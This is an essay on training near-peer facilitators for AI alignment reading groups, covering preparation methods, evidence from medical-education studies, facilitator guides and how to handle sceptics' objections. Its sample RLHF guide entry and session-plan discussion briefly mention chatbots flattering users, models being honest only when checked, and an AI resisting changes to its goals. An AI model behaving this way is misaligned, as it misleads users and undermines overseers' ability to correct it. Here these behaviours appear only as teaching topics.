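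The first Cambridge round gave future facilitators the most thorough preparation in content. Two alignment researchers took ten leaders of local groups through the whole curriculum. If the meetings lasted an hour and a half, as they did in the next round, each researcher spent about ten and a half hours on them over seven weeks, plus preparation. That is roughly two hours of researcher time per future facilitator, which seems a small amount if the facilitator goes on to lead even one cohort. EA Cambridge does not appear to have reported how well the ten facilitated. Most campuses would also struggle to find a researcher who could commit to seven weeks.

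A cheaper method is to go through the session plan with someone who knows the subject. *Near-peers effectively teach clinical documentation skills to early medical students* describes how residents, who are qualified doctors still in training, prepared to lead a workshop on writing up a patient's history. Teaching staff demonstrated ways of engaging a small group and had the residents practise them. The residents then studied the session guide in detail, including its aims and the timing of each activity, and staff answered their questions. Students did equally well on assessments whether a resident or a member of staff led their workshop. All the residents prepared this way, so the comparison can't show how much the preparation helped.

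Facilitators could also rehearse each week's session together. Alignment groups may already do this informally, but none seems to have published an account of it. In a simple version, the facilitators would meet the day before the week's first cohort meets. Each would explain one of the week's ideas without notes, and the others would ask the questions they expect from participants. They would send any questions they couldn't answer to a researcher or an experienced member. An hour-long rehearsal would add about a quarter to a facilitator's weekly work. Facilitators may share the same mistake, so someone who knows more has to attend or at least check their answers.

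The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative pairs each new member of its organising team with an established organiser for a conversation of 15 to 30 minutes every week or two. A group could use the same arrangement for facilitators, and half an hour is probably long enough to sort out two or three confusions about the readings.

Some medical schools test what their tutors know. *Quality assessment of a training program for undergraduate sonography peer tutors* describes an 11-module programme for students who teach ultrasound, with a theory test and a practical examination for the tutors. No alignment programme seems to have published anything similar. As a basic test, a group could ask new facilitators to write a paragraph on each idea that past participants found confusing, such as the difference between inner and outer alignment, and have a researcher mark the answers. Marking five paragraphs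 from each of four facilitators might take an hour.

### What trainees' feedback can show

The results of the ultrasound programme illustrate why satisfaction is weak evidence of good training. The people the tutors taught gave them an average of 6.6 out of 7 for their subject and teaching skills. The tutors rated themselves lower, at 5.5, and averaged about 75% on the theory test. That is a respectable score, but it means they missed a quarter of the marks, and the ratings give no hint of it. (The ratings go back to 2017 and the tests only to 2021, so they don't cover exactly the same tutors.)

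The 80 votes for role-play in the EA Virtual Programs training are an even less direct measure of participants' learning, because they show only that trainees preferred role-play to the presentation. A trainee can enjoy practising with fellow facilitators and still talk too much with a real cohort. Neither McCurdy nor the published accounts of the alignment courses report whether trained facilitators led better discussions.

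Saeri and Noetel collected somewhat better evidence, but only nine participants answered a survey before their course and seven answered one afterwards. Average confidence rose by half a point on a five-point scale, with the largest increase in managing participants and the smallest in asking questions. Survey dropout probably doesn't explain all of the rise. If the seven were among the original nine and none of them had become more confident, the other two would have had to start, on average, 1.75 points below the group's average to produce the same rise.

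However, confidence is an odd target for this kind of training. One participant praised the course for showing them how much they had to learn about something they had thought was easy, so it may have made them a better facilitator but less confident.

Three months later, participants said they listened more actively, summarised more and checked that they had understood people. They also said that more people joined in at their fellowships and book clubs. They saw little or no effect on the wider effective altruism community. The facilitators were reporting on their own work, but they described changes at real events, which are closer to the purpose of the training than ratings at the end of a workshop.

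In *Near-peer teaching in problem-based learning*, medical tutors who took a teaching certificate similarly said the training made them better prepared and more confident, and that simulated tutorials helped them think about the skills they were acquiring. One had not noticed before that open-ended questions mattered.

### Controlled studies of tutor training

Education researchers have rarely tested whether training tutors helps their students. *A meta-analysis of peer-assisted learning on examination performance*, which combined randomised trials in medical education, treats tutor training as a factor that the trials probably did not control. In the randomised trial described in *Medical students can teach communication skills*, all six student tutors had one hour of training in giving feedback, about as long as the workshops for some alignment facilitators. The trial couldn't show what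 that training contributed because it had no untrained tutors for comparison.

Celebi, Griewatz and colleagues (2019), in *Three different ways of training ultrasound student-tutors yield significant gains*, compared three kinds of ultrasound training. They accepted medical students as tutors in the order they applied, and gave them all the same day and a half of training in how to teach. For their ultrasound training, five tutors took a five-day course, three spent at least 21 days in hospital ultrasound laboratories, and ten took the course followed by a 21-day placement.

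The tutors then taught fifth-year students. Before and after this teaching, the students had eight minutes to find and label up to 14 structures in the body. Examiners marked the images out of 28 without knowing how the tutors had trained. Students' average scores rose by 9.2 points with tutors who had trained on the course, 9.8 with tutors who had trained on the placement and 9.0 with tutors who had done both. The average score more than doubled in each group.

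The similarity is encouraging for a group that can offer only a short training, but Celebi and colleagues warn that their study was too small to detect differences between the groups. They estimated that they needed more than 160 students in each group, and only 75 students in total completed both tests. Every tutor took the same teaching course, so the results can't show whether it helped.

Celebi and colleagues also stress that they were teaching very simple skills. They cite a study in which student tutors taught ultrasound of the heart, a more complex examination, and did not match staff even after a three-week placement. In another study, half an hour of training and a week of self-study were enough for tutors to teach ultrasound of muscles and joints. Tutors apparently need more subject training to teach harder material. A facilitator who has to judge arguments about deception in AI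 systems probably needs more training than one who only explains how developers train a chatbot.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing training in how to teach. They randomly divided 122 student tutors at three Chinese universities into two equal groups. Each tutor led six sessions over 12 weeks with six to eight first-year students, and both groups taught the same material. One group attended a two-hour workshop on peer teaching and how to assess it. Teaching staff then observed these tutors several times and gave them feedback, and the tutors wrote a journal entry after every session. The other group taught in the usual way.

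Both sets of students averaged just over 3 out of 10 on a test at the start. At the end, those with the trained and observed tutors averaged 7.9, and the others averaged 5.3. That 2.6-mark difference is very large for a two-hour workshop and some feedback, especially since all the tutors already had at least a year's experience of peer teaching.

The published figures also have problems. The test had ten multiple-choice questions, so every student's mark must be a whole number. Whole-number marks that average 3.2 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.4, even if everyone scored 3 or 4. Zhang and colleagues report 0.19. They may have averaged the marks for each tutor's students first, but they don't say so. Some effect sizes also don't match the averages. The difference in students' ratings of their tutors is about 1.3 standard deviations when calculated from the published averages,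 but the paper gives 0.47.

The result therefore deserves little weight until someone replicates it. Even if it is correct, most of the benefit may have come from the observation and feedback rather than the workshop. A student group could easily copy the two-hour workshop, but providing trained observers for several sessions of every cohort would be much harder.

An alignment programme could run its own trial by training a randomly chosen half of its new facilitators before the course and the rest afterwards, but the trial would need to be large. With 100 facilitators, as in the EA Virtual Programs training, and one cohort each, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.56 standard deviations in cohorts' average results. With 28, as in Cambridge in 2021, the difference would have to be more than one standard deviation for the same chance of detection. In the Limburg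 health sciences courses, having a staff tutor rather than a student tutor made a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations. If training had an effect of that size, the trial would need nearly 600 cohorts to detect it. Testing participants at the start as well would reduce that number, because the organisers could then allow for what each cohort already knew.

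## What should a facilitator guide contain?

A facilitator guide is written advice on leading discussions, usually with notes on each week's topic. Facilitators forget some of their training, but they can keep the guide open during the session. The guide for the 2021 Cambridge course combined general tips with questions for every week. BlueDot puts much of its advice directly into the session plan, beside the activity it applies to, so facilitators see it when they need it.

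### The parts of a guide

Some parts of a guide help a facilitator who doesn't know the subject well, and others help one who hasn't led many discussions.

| Part | What it gives the facilitator | What it mainly replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Learning aims | The few ideas that participants should leave with | Content knowledge |
| Short explanation | A correct account of the topic in plain words | Content knowledge |
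| Expected answers | A way to tell whether an answer is right or complete | Content knowledge |
| Common misconceptions | Mistakes to listen for, with corrections | Content knowledge |
| Timed activities | An order of work in which everybody takes part | Facilitation skill |
| General tips | Something to say when nobody speaks or one person won't stop | Facilitation skill |
| Questions in order of difficulty | An easy start, and somewhere to go next | Both |
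| Advice on what to cut | A decision, made in advance, about what matters least | Both |

BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024), written for its March 2024 course, is strongest on timed activities. The third session covers reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human judgements of its answers. It lasts an hour and 50 minutes, including a five-minute break, and works as follows:

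1. Participants write down questions about the readings, look at each other's and discuss them (20 minutes).
2. One participant summarises constitutional AI, a method in which an AI system does much of the judging by following written principles. Everyone then writes from memory how RLHF could produce an assistant that follows Wikipedia's style manual, compares notes with a partner and returns to the group (30 minutes).
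3. After the break, each participant picks a known problem with RLHF and guesses its cause. They explain it to one partner, look for remedies with another, and try to make a real chatbot show one of the problems before a group discussion (40 minutes).
4. Participants write down what they learned and what they would change about the session, then talk about it (15 minutes).

A beginner who follows this plan doesn't need much skill at drawing out quiet participants, because everyone writes before the group talks and everyone speaks to a partner.

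The plan gives less help with content. It has a table of ten problems, such as chatbots that repeat a user's opinions back to them, for participants to classify as outer misalignment, inner misalignment or neither. The table has no answers, although past participants have often confused the two kinds of misalignment. BlueDot Impact warns that the constitutional AI exercise can confuse people and asks facilitators to visit the pairs and help, which assumes that the facilitators understand the exercise. BlueDot lets other groups adapt its sample answers to exercises, and a group with near-peer facilitators would benefit from copying the relevant ones into the plan.

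*Week 7*, an undated plan for a 90-minute session on how AI systems can learn the wrong goals, covers more of the subject. It lists what participants should be able to do afterwards and gives sample questions, some with hints. One question asks why an AI system wouldn't want people to change its goals, and the hint is "future utility function vs. current utility function." An expert will see that the system would judge the change by its current goals, and that a future version with different goals would usually do worse by that standard. A near-peer may learn nothing from the hint. Expected answers need to be written in full sentences, because facilitators who need help probably can't expand a hint like this themselves.

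Learning aims are most useful when a facilitator can check them. The first aim in MIT's *Week 2*, a session plan on outer alignment, is for participants to explain the difference between the goal developers intend and the measurable substitute they use in training. A facilitator can check this by asking someone to explain it at the end of the session. Another aim builds in a conclusion by asking participants to evaluate how methods such as RLHF "somewhat improve alignment while still leaving important gaps". Someone who decided that RLHF left no important gaps, or that it made matters worse, would apparently have missed the aim. A better version would ask participants to argue how much RLHF improves alignment and say what evidence would change their minds. That would also suit AI Safety USC, a student group at the University of Southern California, whose aims in *Key points* include giving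 participants time to develop their own views rather than defer to others.

Former facilitators are well placed to write a list of common misconceptions because they have heard them. For one of her optional training sessions at EA Virtual Programs, McCurdy used a shared document of common questions, criticisms and misconceptions about effective altruism, with suggested replies. Facilitators began by voting for the five they had heard most often. Of the 20 who said what they had found most valuable about the session, 8 named the document and 9 named the discussions. An alignment group could build its own list in the same way, but someone who knows the subject should check the replies.

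McCurdy also collected ten tips from experienced facilitators, each pairing a common problem with a simple response. For example, if somebody uses jargon, the facilitator can ask them to define it. If everyone agrees, the facilitator can ask whether anyone can think of a reason to disagree, and if the room goes silent, they can wait.

### How to word the questions

BlueDot changed the questions in its session plans throughout the March 2024 course. Jones reports that asking groups "how could you improve" a proposal seemed more productive than asking only why it might be insufficient for safety or whether it would be useful.

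Asking participants to improve a proposal plausibly produces more discussion than asking whether it would be useful or what its flaws are. A group can answer "Would it be useful?" with "Probably" and have nothing left to say, and a group asked to list flaws may stop after finding three. To improve a proposal, participants have to find a flaw, suggest a change and consider whether the change would work, so each suggestion gives the others something to respond to.

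But the finding is an impression from running the course, not an experimental result. Jones doesn't define "productive" or explain how BlueDot compared the questions. BlueDot had reviewed recordings of some sessions, but he mentions these only in relation to how much group discussion cohorts wanted. BlueDot was also changing other parts of the plans and giving facilitators more guidance, which could have improved the discussions.

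The wording also has a drawback, because asking a group to improve a proposal invites them to assume that it's worth improving. In the debate proposal, for example, two AI systems argue so that a person can judge between them. Participants in BlueDot's session on debate think of ways to make it more robust, then ask a partner which ideas would help, how to test them and why they might fail. These are good questions, but none of them is about whether debate can work at all. A participant who thinks the more persuasive system will win, whether or not it is right, has to raise this as a problem with someone's suggested improvement. This matters in a student group that hopes its members will later work on such proposals.

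A guide can keep the productive question and follow it with one that lets participants reject the proposal, such as "What result would persuade you to give up on this approach?" An organiser with several cohorts could test the wording by asking half of them to improve debate and then criticise another proposal, and the other half to do the reverse. Someone could then listen to recordings and count how many people spoke and how many different reasons they gave for and against each proposal.

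Statements for participants to vote on need similar care. BlueDot found that participants agreed with each other too much, and tried different statements during the week. *Week 7* includes bolder ones, such as the claim that adversarial training (training a system on inputs chosen to make it fail) can "fully" solve the problem of learning the wrong goal. But participants can also agree in rejecting a bold statement, and hardly anyone will defend the word "fully". They would probably disagree more about whether adversarial training makes a system safe enough to release.

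### A guide entry on learning from human feedback

The following entry shows one way to combine these parts for a near-peer facilitator with 45 minutes for discussion. The aim is for participants to explain how RLHF works and why an answer people prefer may not be good.

**Explanation.** Developers start with a model that has already learned to write by predicting text. People compare pairs of its answers and choose the better answer in each pair. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

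A participant who has studied machine learning may ask what the scores mean. In the standard version, if answers A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so a high score means people would probably prefer the answer to the alternatives. The answer may still be false, and every alternative may have been bad.

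**Misconceptions.** Two are especially likely:

- "People check every answer the model learns from." People judge only a sample. The reward model scores the answers produced during the later training, so its mistakes can affect the finished system even when nobody has seen them.
- "If a chatbot flatters its users, the training has broken down." The training may have worked exactly as designed. If the people comparing answers liked those that agreed with them, an accurate reward model will score agreement highly. In that case the fault lies in what the developers rewarded, which makes it a problem of outer alignment.

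**Questions.** The first needs no technical knowledge, the second applies the explanation, and the third has no complete answer.

| Question | What a good answer includes | If the group is stuck |
|---|---|---|
| When did you last give something a good rating without checking it properly? What did you go by? | Signs of quality that are easy to see, such as confidence, length, politeness or a neat layout | Ask about restaurant reviews or student feedback forms |
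| People compare summaries of a long book they haven't read. What will the reward model learn, and how could you improve the process? | It may learn to prefer fluent summaries with invented details. People could read the book, check one chapter each or use an AI system to find mistakes, but each remedy costs time or introduces new errors | Ask which mistakes a reader could spot from the summary alone |
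| A chatbot is honest whenever people can check its answers. Should we expect it to be honest when they can't? | It may have learned to be honest, or to give answers that people approve of. Both would look the same in the cases people checked. Secretly checking hard cases, or studying the model's internal workings, could help to tell them apart | Ask how a teacher could tell whether a pupil behaves well only when watched |

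A facilitator guide should explain where researchers disagree, such as on whether RLHF has made AI safer. Some think it has, because it helps models follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and gives researchers practice in supervising them. Others worry that it made chatbots profitable sooner, which sped up the development of more powerful systems, and that it can hide bad behaviour without removing the cause. *Lecture4 alignment*, a set of UC San Diego slides that cites a September 2025 document, notes that RLHF methods also improve reasoning and reduce made-up answers. The facilitator should present both positions and ask what each side would expect to see if it were right, without saying which side is right.

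If the discussion starts late, the facilitator should drop the formula and the third question. They should keep the second question if the next session covers how to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily check, as it did in BlueDot's 2024 course, because that question introduces the problem.

The entry takes about five minutes to read. It identifies the question the facilitator isn't supposed to settle, though it won't prepare them for every question about RLHF.

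### When to leave the plan

A detailed plan helps a beginner, but it can also make the discussion feel like a series of tasks. BlueDot's RLHF session has 15 timed steps besides the break, none longer than 12 minutes. With the break, they take 103 of the 110 minutes. The other seven minutes have to cover closing the online rooms after three rounds of pair work, which takes a minute each time, and anything that goes wrong. If a participant says something interesting in the eleventh minute of a discussion, a nervous facilitator may cut them off.

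Only about 2% of responses to BlueDot's survey at the end of the March course were complaints that sessions felt rushed. Jones reports that, in response, BlueDot cut less important parts of activities to make room for unstructured discussion and reminded facilitators that the times were guidelines. Smaller cohorts wanted more discussion as a whole group, while larger ones wanted more time in pairs or small rooms. A guide could therefore include two sets of timings, one for four people and one for ten.

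Other guides make the plan easier to change. *Alignment and RLHF*, a student group's session plan, has 150 minutes of reading and discussion but labels a 30-minute block as optional, so a facilitator who is running late knows what to drop. Northeastern University's *Facilitator Guide* (2026), for a workshop on using AI in teaching, is an outline "for extemporaneous delivery, not a script". It provides prompts instead of sentences to read aloud and notes that the live demonstration is the most flexible part. It also gives the purpose of each segment, so a facilitator can replace an activity with a better one.

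The timings in a plan also need checking. In *Week 7*, the first activity runs from minute 30 to minute 70, but the second starts at minute 50. A facilitator who gives the first activity its full 40 minutes has only 15 left before the wrap-up, and the second activity's main discussion alone should take 25. Experienced facilitators would notice this and shorten something, but a beginner might not discover it until the second activity was due to start. The plan does advise facilitators to prioritise, since they won't have time for every question.

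Facilitators in 2021 often departed from the guide. Some let participants write and vote on questions, or planned the discussion with them in a shared document. Others had each participant choose a week, summarise its readings and chair the discussion. These changes gave participants more of the facilitator's job, which could be difficult for a new facilitator to arrange. The facilitators who described these changes had been asked what worked well, so their answers probably leave out any that failed.

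Sometimes participants change the subject themselves. In *Blue Dot AI Alignment Course* (2025), one participant wrote that the discussions in the RLHF week had made them think the training method mattered less than where its underlying principles came from. Whose principles an AI system should follow is an important question about constitutional AI, and probably a better use of ten minutes than another problem from the table, but a facilitator determined to finish the activities might have treated it as a tangent. Near-peers may find it hard to tell a useful change of subject from a distraction, so it helps to have the aims in front of them. The group can stay with a new question if it serves one of the aims; otherwise, the facilitator can use McCurdy's tip and suggest returning to it afterwards.

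Facilitators don't need to vary the format just because it has become familiar. A couple of participants in BlueDot's June 2024 course found the plans repetitive, but Jones kept the repeated structures because he thought they taught the concepts very well. A familiar structure also helps new facilitators, who can explain it once and then concentrate on what people are saying.

### Keeping the guide up to date

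BlueDot's courses changed considerably between March 2024 and 2026. The table compares the 2024 plan with the outline in *Unit 1*, the opening page of BlueDot Impact's 2026 Technical AI Safety course.

| | AI Alignment, March 2024 | Technical AI Safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main part of the course | Seven sessions, followed by a project | Six units |
| Place of RLHF | Subject of the third session, with constitutional AI | One of three parts of the second unit |
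| Preparation or study time | 2 to 3 hours for the session | 1 hour 10 minutes for the part |
| Testing AI systems for danger | No session of its own | A unit, including a choice of four companies' safety tests |
| Limiting the harm AI could do | No session of its own | A unit on building defences |

RLHF now takes up about a third of the study time in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2*. The unit also has optional readings on deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about written safety rules before they answer, and on detecting scheming, which is when a model hides what it is really trying to do. A facilitator who learned from the 2024 plan could still explain RLHF correctly but might know little about these other two topics.

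Some parts of a guide go out of date faster than others. The explanation of RLHF from 2024 is still sound, and so are most of the discussion activities, but the chatbot exercise is more likely to be out of date. BlueDot recorded that in March 2024 it could reproduce all but two of the ten problems in ChatGPT 3.5, but a facilitator can't assume that a current model will fail in the same ways. If it doesn't, participants may spend seven minutes trying to find failures without success and conclude that the problem has been solved.

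Time estimates need revising too. An earlier 2026 version of the *Unit 2* page allowed 15 minutes for three readings on RLHF, while a later version allows 35 minutes for readings with the same titles. A group that read during the session and relied on the first estimate might have lost 20 minutes of discussion.

BlueDot revises its materials much more often than most student groups could. Between March and June 2024, it removed an introductory week that had confused participants, added a session on robustness, unlearning and control, and replaced some readings to keep up with three months of progress. BlueDot Impact's *June 2024 alignment course updates* (2024) also describes ongoing week-to-week changes in response to feedback, which is why BlueDot asked facilitators to wait until just before each session to copy its plan.

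A student group could divide the work of updating the guide by how fast the material changes. After each session, facilitators can note which questions got little discussion, which activities ran over and what participants misunderstood. One named organiser can then correct the timings and wording within the week. Before each term, a researcher or experienced member should check the explanations, expected answers and points of disagreement. At 20 minutes per entry, a guide with eight entries would take under three hours to check. The facilitator should try any exercise that uses a live model the day before the session, since a check made months earlier may be out of date.

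The guide also has to be short enough for people to read and maintain. Jones has advised against writing a guide for organisers on how to run a course, because people usually don't read such guides and they are hard to keep up to date. He preferred templates with instructions in the document itself. McCurdy had a similar problem with facilitators, some of whom asked for advice she had already sent them.

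Revisers won't always agree about what is out of date. In March 2024, BlueDot taught AI control, which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they try to cause harm, in its session on governance. In June it moved the topic to a new session on robustness and unlearning, and by October BlueDot was considering dropping it, partly because it had found few good readings. The *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025), from another introductory fellowship, devotes a full week to control. A group that copies either course should record when it copied the course and why it kept or dropped a topic, so that the next organiser doesn't treat an old judgement as settled.

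## What happens when a facilitator cannot answer a hard objection?

A hard objection is a serious challenge to an argument in the course that the readings do not settle. Even experienced facilitators face such objections. AI Safety Fundamentals, which required its facilitators to have done previous work in a relevant area, told applicants that facilitators often learned something by researching questions they couldn't answer immediately. Near-peer facilitators will probably get stuck more often, and the right response depends on why they are stuck.

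| Situation | What the facilitator should do | What happens if they misjudge it |
|---|---|---|
| An answer exists, but the facilitator doesn't know it | Find it and bring it to the next session | The participant concludes that nobody has an answer |
| Experts disagree | Explain what each side believes and why | The group hears one side's opinion as fact |
| The objection is right and the course material is wrong | Say so, and correct the material | The group defends a mistake and teaches it again next term |

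Some people who are skeptical about AI risk have never heard a good answer to their objections. Trötzmüller (2022) interviewed 22 people in the effective altruism movement for *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*. They doubted that AI could plausibly cause human extinction or thought the movement overrated the problem. Some had well-reasoned arguments. Before the interviews, he had also met people whose arguments had already been convincingly refuted, but who had never come across the reply and had stopped thinking about the subject. One interviewee had never really got an answer to why nobody was discussing a total ban on AI development. People have since argued publicly for and against pauses, so a facilitator could now prepare a decent answer in an evening.

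A reading list can make experts seem to agree more than they do. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on 17 interviews with AI safety experts. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a misaligned AI taking over, but the interviewer met more opposition to such views than expected. The interviewer also thought the field was more divided on many important questions than an outsider might infer.

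Course material can also be wrong. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote that over two or three years he and many others in the field had become more sceptical of the classic arguments for AI risk, partly because of new criticisms (Garfinkel, in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*). When another commenter said people had noticed the problems earlier, Garfinkel agreed that some had written good critiques more than a decade before. A student who raised these points in a discussion group at that time might have been right about the argument, even if AI was dangerous for other reasons.

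A facilitator often can't tell which of the three situations they are in while six people wait for a reply, so they need a response that is safe in all of them.

### Bad responses

Bluffing is tempting because not knowing is uncomfortable. One university teacher quoted in *Reciprocal cognitive and emotional interaction in STEMM university learning and teaching* "really, really" hates being asked something they can't answer, though they accept that they can't know everything. Anatomy instructors interviewed for *Exploring perceptions of alternative assessment and grading in graduate anatomy education* thought that young teaching assistants might feel particular pressure to know everything. Student facilitators probably feel this pressure too, though nobody seems to have measured how often they bluff. If a facilitator does bluff, participants are unlikely to notice, and those who later become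 facilitators may repeat the wrong answer to their own cohorts.

Some facilitators might appeal to famous researchers instead of answering the objection. This fails as an argument when equally famous researchers disagree, and it can confirm a sceptic's suspicions. Another respected name would not reassure one of Trötzmüller's interviewees, who worried that the belief in AI risk could be traced back to a few thinkers the movement respects, and that people outside it did not seem to reach the same conclusion on their own.

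Sending a link is a politer version of the same response. In *How I failed to form views on AI safety*, a Finnish data scientist describes several years of trying to understand why her friends worried about AI. When she disagreed, they often sent her something to read, but it rarely addressed what had confused her. If she said she had already read it, they might give up and tell her it was fine to have different views. She wanted them to explain why they thought the reading answered her question.

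She eventually asked three people with machine learning backgrounds what had first convinced them. All three named *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. She had read it too, but it had made her take the risk less seriously. So the text that persuaded a facilitator may be a poor reply to someone else's objection.

A facilitator can also thank the participant and move on without answering the objection. *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* gives a second-hand account of a student who joined an introductory fellowship in effective altruism. In the first session, the organisers invited criticism of the movement's basic arguments. They were grateful for the student's criticisms but gave no satisfying reply, and they built later sessions on the claims he had questioned without returning to his objections. He came to feel that the movement only appeared to let people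 choose for themselves. The organisers might remember this differently. A facilitator who is short of time could easily do the same without meaning to.

The remaining mistake is to treat doubt as ignorance. Only 10% of Trötzmüller's interviewees said they had spent less than ten hours reading, thinking and talking about AI safety, and 40% said they had spent at least a hundred. A fellowship of eight 90-minute meetings, with two hours of reading for each, takes 28 hours, so many of these sceptics had studied the subject for longer than a typical near-peer facilitator. Trötzmüller recruited people because they were sceptical, so his figures show that informed doubt exists but not how common it is.

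The data scientist had a degree in machine learning and several years of paid work in it when she took AGI Safety Fundamentals, the online course that grew out of the Cambridge programme. She said little in the first meetings. As the weeks went by she spoke more, but as what she calls "me but AI safety compatible", using the right slang and describing the problem as something "we" should work on. Her facilitator could reasonably have mistaken this for growing confidence. After meetings she felt relieved that nobody had noticed. The discussions couldn't change her real intuitions because she could no longer easily reach them there.

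She doesn't blame her facilitator, and she thinks she was probably wrong to suspect that people were mostly judging whether she was worth persuading. But her account is a reason not to treat lively agreement as a sign that a cohort has resolved its doubts.

### Do sceptics leave?

Sceptics who get poor answers might stop coming, leaving the group with people who agree more. A student from another university gives some first-hand evidence of this in a reply to *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, a post by Dave Banerjee, who had resigned as president of Columbia University's effective altruism group. The student describes helping to restart a similar group and then leaving, despite enjoying the members' company, because they would not engage with criticisms of AI safety or question their own beliefs.

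Banerjee describes a milder form of the same process, in which participants are not driven away but get much less reason to stay. In the last week of a course he facilitated, he asked five participants what they thought was the world's most pressing problem. Two said AI safety, two global health and one climate change. He encouraged the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences and advanced programmes, although neither had a background in AI, and did not follow up with the other three.

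Organisers and other readers disputed how much this proved. One thought that two out of five was weak evidence of groupthink, and that it would be more useful to ask whether the two could explain their reasons in their own words. An organiser at the University of Waterloo had seen none of the problems Banerjee described, though that group doesn't run an introductory fellowship. Another reader pointed out that published advice already tells facilitators to guide the conversation rather than convince people, though this doesn't show whether facilitators follow it. Banerjee himself suspected that he was overestimating facilitators' influence, since people who become heavily involved may already have held similar views.

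The wider claim, that groups systematically lose their most critical members, is still conjecture. *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* illustrates it with two imaginary students. Alice questions the assumptions, is thanked but not answered, and is unimpressed, while Bob wants a purpose in life and is delighted to find one. A reader called this the "merest speculation" and replied that one could as easily imagine a sceptic who is drawn to the movement and a believer who joins something else. Course organisers hear little from people who drop out, so nobody can say how many left over an unanswered objection and how many left for other reasons, such as too much homework.

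An invented example shows why the question matters. Suppose that 40 of 100 participants begin a course sceptical that advanced AI is a serious danger, and 60 begin convinced. Nobody changes their mind, but 40% of the sceptics and 70% of the convinced finish the course. That leaves 16 sceptics and 42 convinced participants. The convinced share has risen from 60% to 72%, and an organiser who compared surveys from the first and last weeks might conclude that the course had persuaded people. If the group then picks facilitators from those who finished, sceptical facilitators will be rarer too, and future sceptics will be less likely to meet one. The overall retention in this example, 58%, is well within the range that courses report.

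Most of the accounts above come from effective altruism groups, where AI safety competes with global health and other causes. People who join an alignment group have already chosen the subject, so they can't complain of being steered towards it, but they can still object if organisers call a course a discussion and treat one conclusion as correct.

Some participants want more disagreement than their course provides. One person who took AGI Safety Fundamentals had hoped for arguments for and against AI being an existential risk, found few, and didn't change their mind much. Another wished the course had more counter-arguments to the classic case for AI risk. A reader of Banerjee's post described a helpful AI safety reading list that linked to no substantive criticism. A facilitator who has seen only one side of an argument will be surprised by objections that are well known elsewhere. The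 easiest improvement may be to assign a reading by a good critic the same week as the argument.

### Teaching and recruiting

A facilitator who also recruits for the field has a reason to win the argument. Groups want members who go on to work in AI safety, and an organiser can count those members but not the people who reached their own careful conclusions. *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* mentions an organiser who admitted they would "kind of want to" play a series of moves that would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher. After running a retreat for students from four universities, Banerjee felt he had failed because he had convinced nobody, although he knew that convincing them wasn't supposed to be the goal.

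These people were not dishonest. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone within decades will want others to help, and may see an hour spent on a clever objection as wasted. The pressure is also hard to notice in oneself, because a facilitator who sees a participant nod at a weak reply has little reason to check whether it was any good.

There is a good case that teaching and recruiting are compatible. AI safety needs people who can find mistakes in proposals, and somebody who accepts every argument in the readings hasn't shown they can do that. Recruits who haven't heard the main objections will also meet them later, perhaps in a job interview. One person who replied to Banerjee says senior people in the San Francisco Bay Area pressed them to explain why they worried about AI and to answer counter-arguments. Another recalls that senior people didn't take them seriously because their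 reasons for agreeing were sloppy.

At least one funder says it acts on this principle. The head of the university groups team at the Centre for Effective Altruism replied to Banerjee that her team most often declines to support a group because its organisers agree with the ideas without understanding them or the important arguments around them. The team tests their understanding in interviews by raising several counter-arguments, and tells unsuccessful applicants to learn the common arguments before starting a group. She admits that the team approves some organisers it shouldn't.

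But the two aims are compatible mainly in the long run. During an argument, when the other participants look persuaded, a facilitator sees no immediate gain from admitting that the sceptic has a point. Any benefit to the field would come years later, and may come from someone outside that group.

Another reader of Banerjee's post asked whether it was bad for AI to dominate the movement if it really was the most important problem. The answer depends partly on what the group has promised. A group can tell people that it thinks AI is dangerous and hopes some of them will work on the problem, so that they can judge its arguments with that in mind. A group that calls its course a neutral inquiry but treats participants' doubts as obstacles is harder to defend. Groups can also reduce the conflict by having someone other than the facilitator discuss careers with participants, preferably after the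 course has covered the main objections.

### A better response

A facilitator who doesn't know the answer can still handle an objection well. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees couldn't see why anyone would let an AI system both devise a solution and carry it out, since people would surely check the solution first. If a participant made that argument, the facilitator could respond as follows:

1. Restate the objection at full strength. Companies lose money when an AI system makes a mistake, so they have good reason to check its plans, and a dangerous plan would have to get past people whose job is to stop it. The facilitator asks the participant whether that is a fair version.
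2. Find the premise it attacks. The argument in the readings assumes that AI systems will act without a person approving every step.
3. Say what is known. Companies already use AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, so people do not in fact approve every step.
4. Admit the gap. The facilitator doesn't know how carefully companies check these agents where a mistake would do most harm.
5. Assign someone to check. The question should be narrow enough to answer in about an hour. The participant who objected could work with somebody who disagrees, so that the objection doesn't become homework for one person.
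6. Report back next week. The pair get five minutes at the start of the session, including when they found nothing or the objection still stands. If the course material was wrong, the facilitator tells the organiser, who corrects it.

The order matters because someone who replies before restating the objection may answer an easier one. Finding the premise also makes the admission more useful, because "I don't know how carefully companies check" gives the group something to look up instead of ending the discussion, as a bare "I don't know" does. The organisers in the second-hand account left out reporting back, which is probably the easiest step to forget, so the facilitator should write it into the next session plan immediately.

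If experts disagree about the objection, the pair won't settle it in an hour. They can look for one good statement of each position and work out where the two writers disagree. A facilitator who expects the disagreement can ask participants to argue the side they find less convincing. One reply to Banerjee recommends making it normal to ask people for the strongest counter-argument to the claim they have just made. Facilitators can start by answering that question about their own claims.

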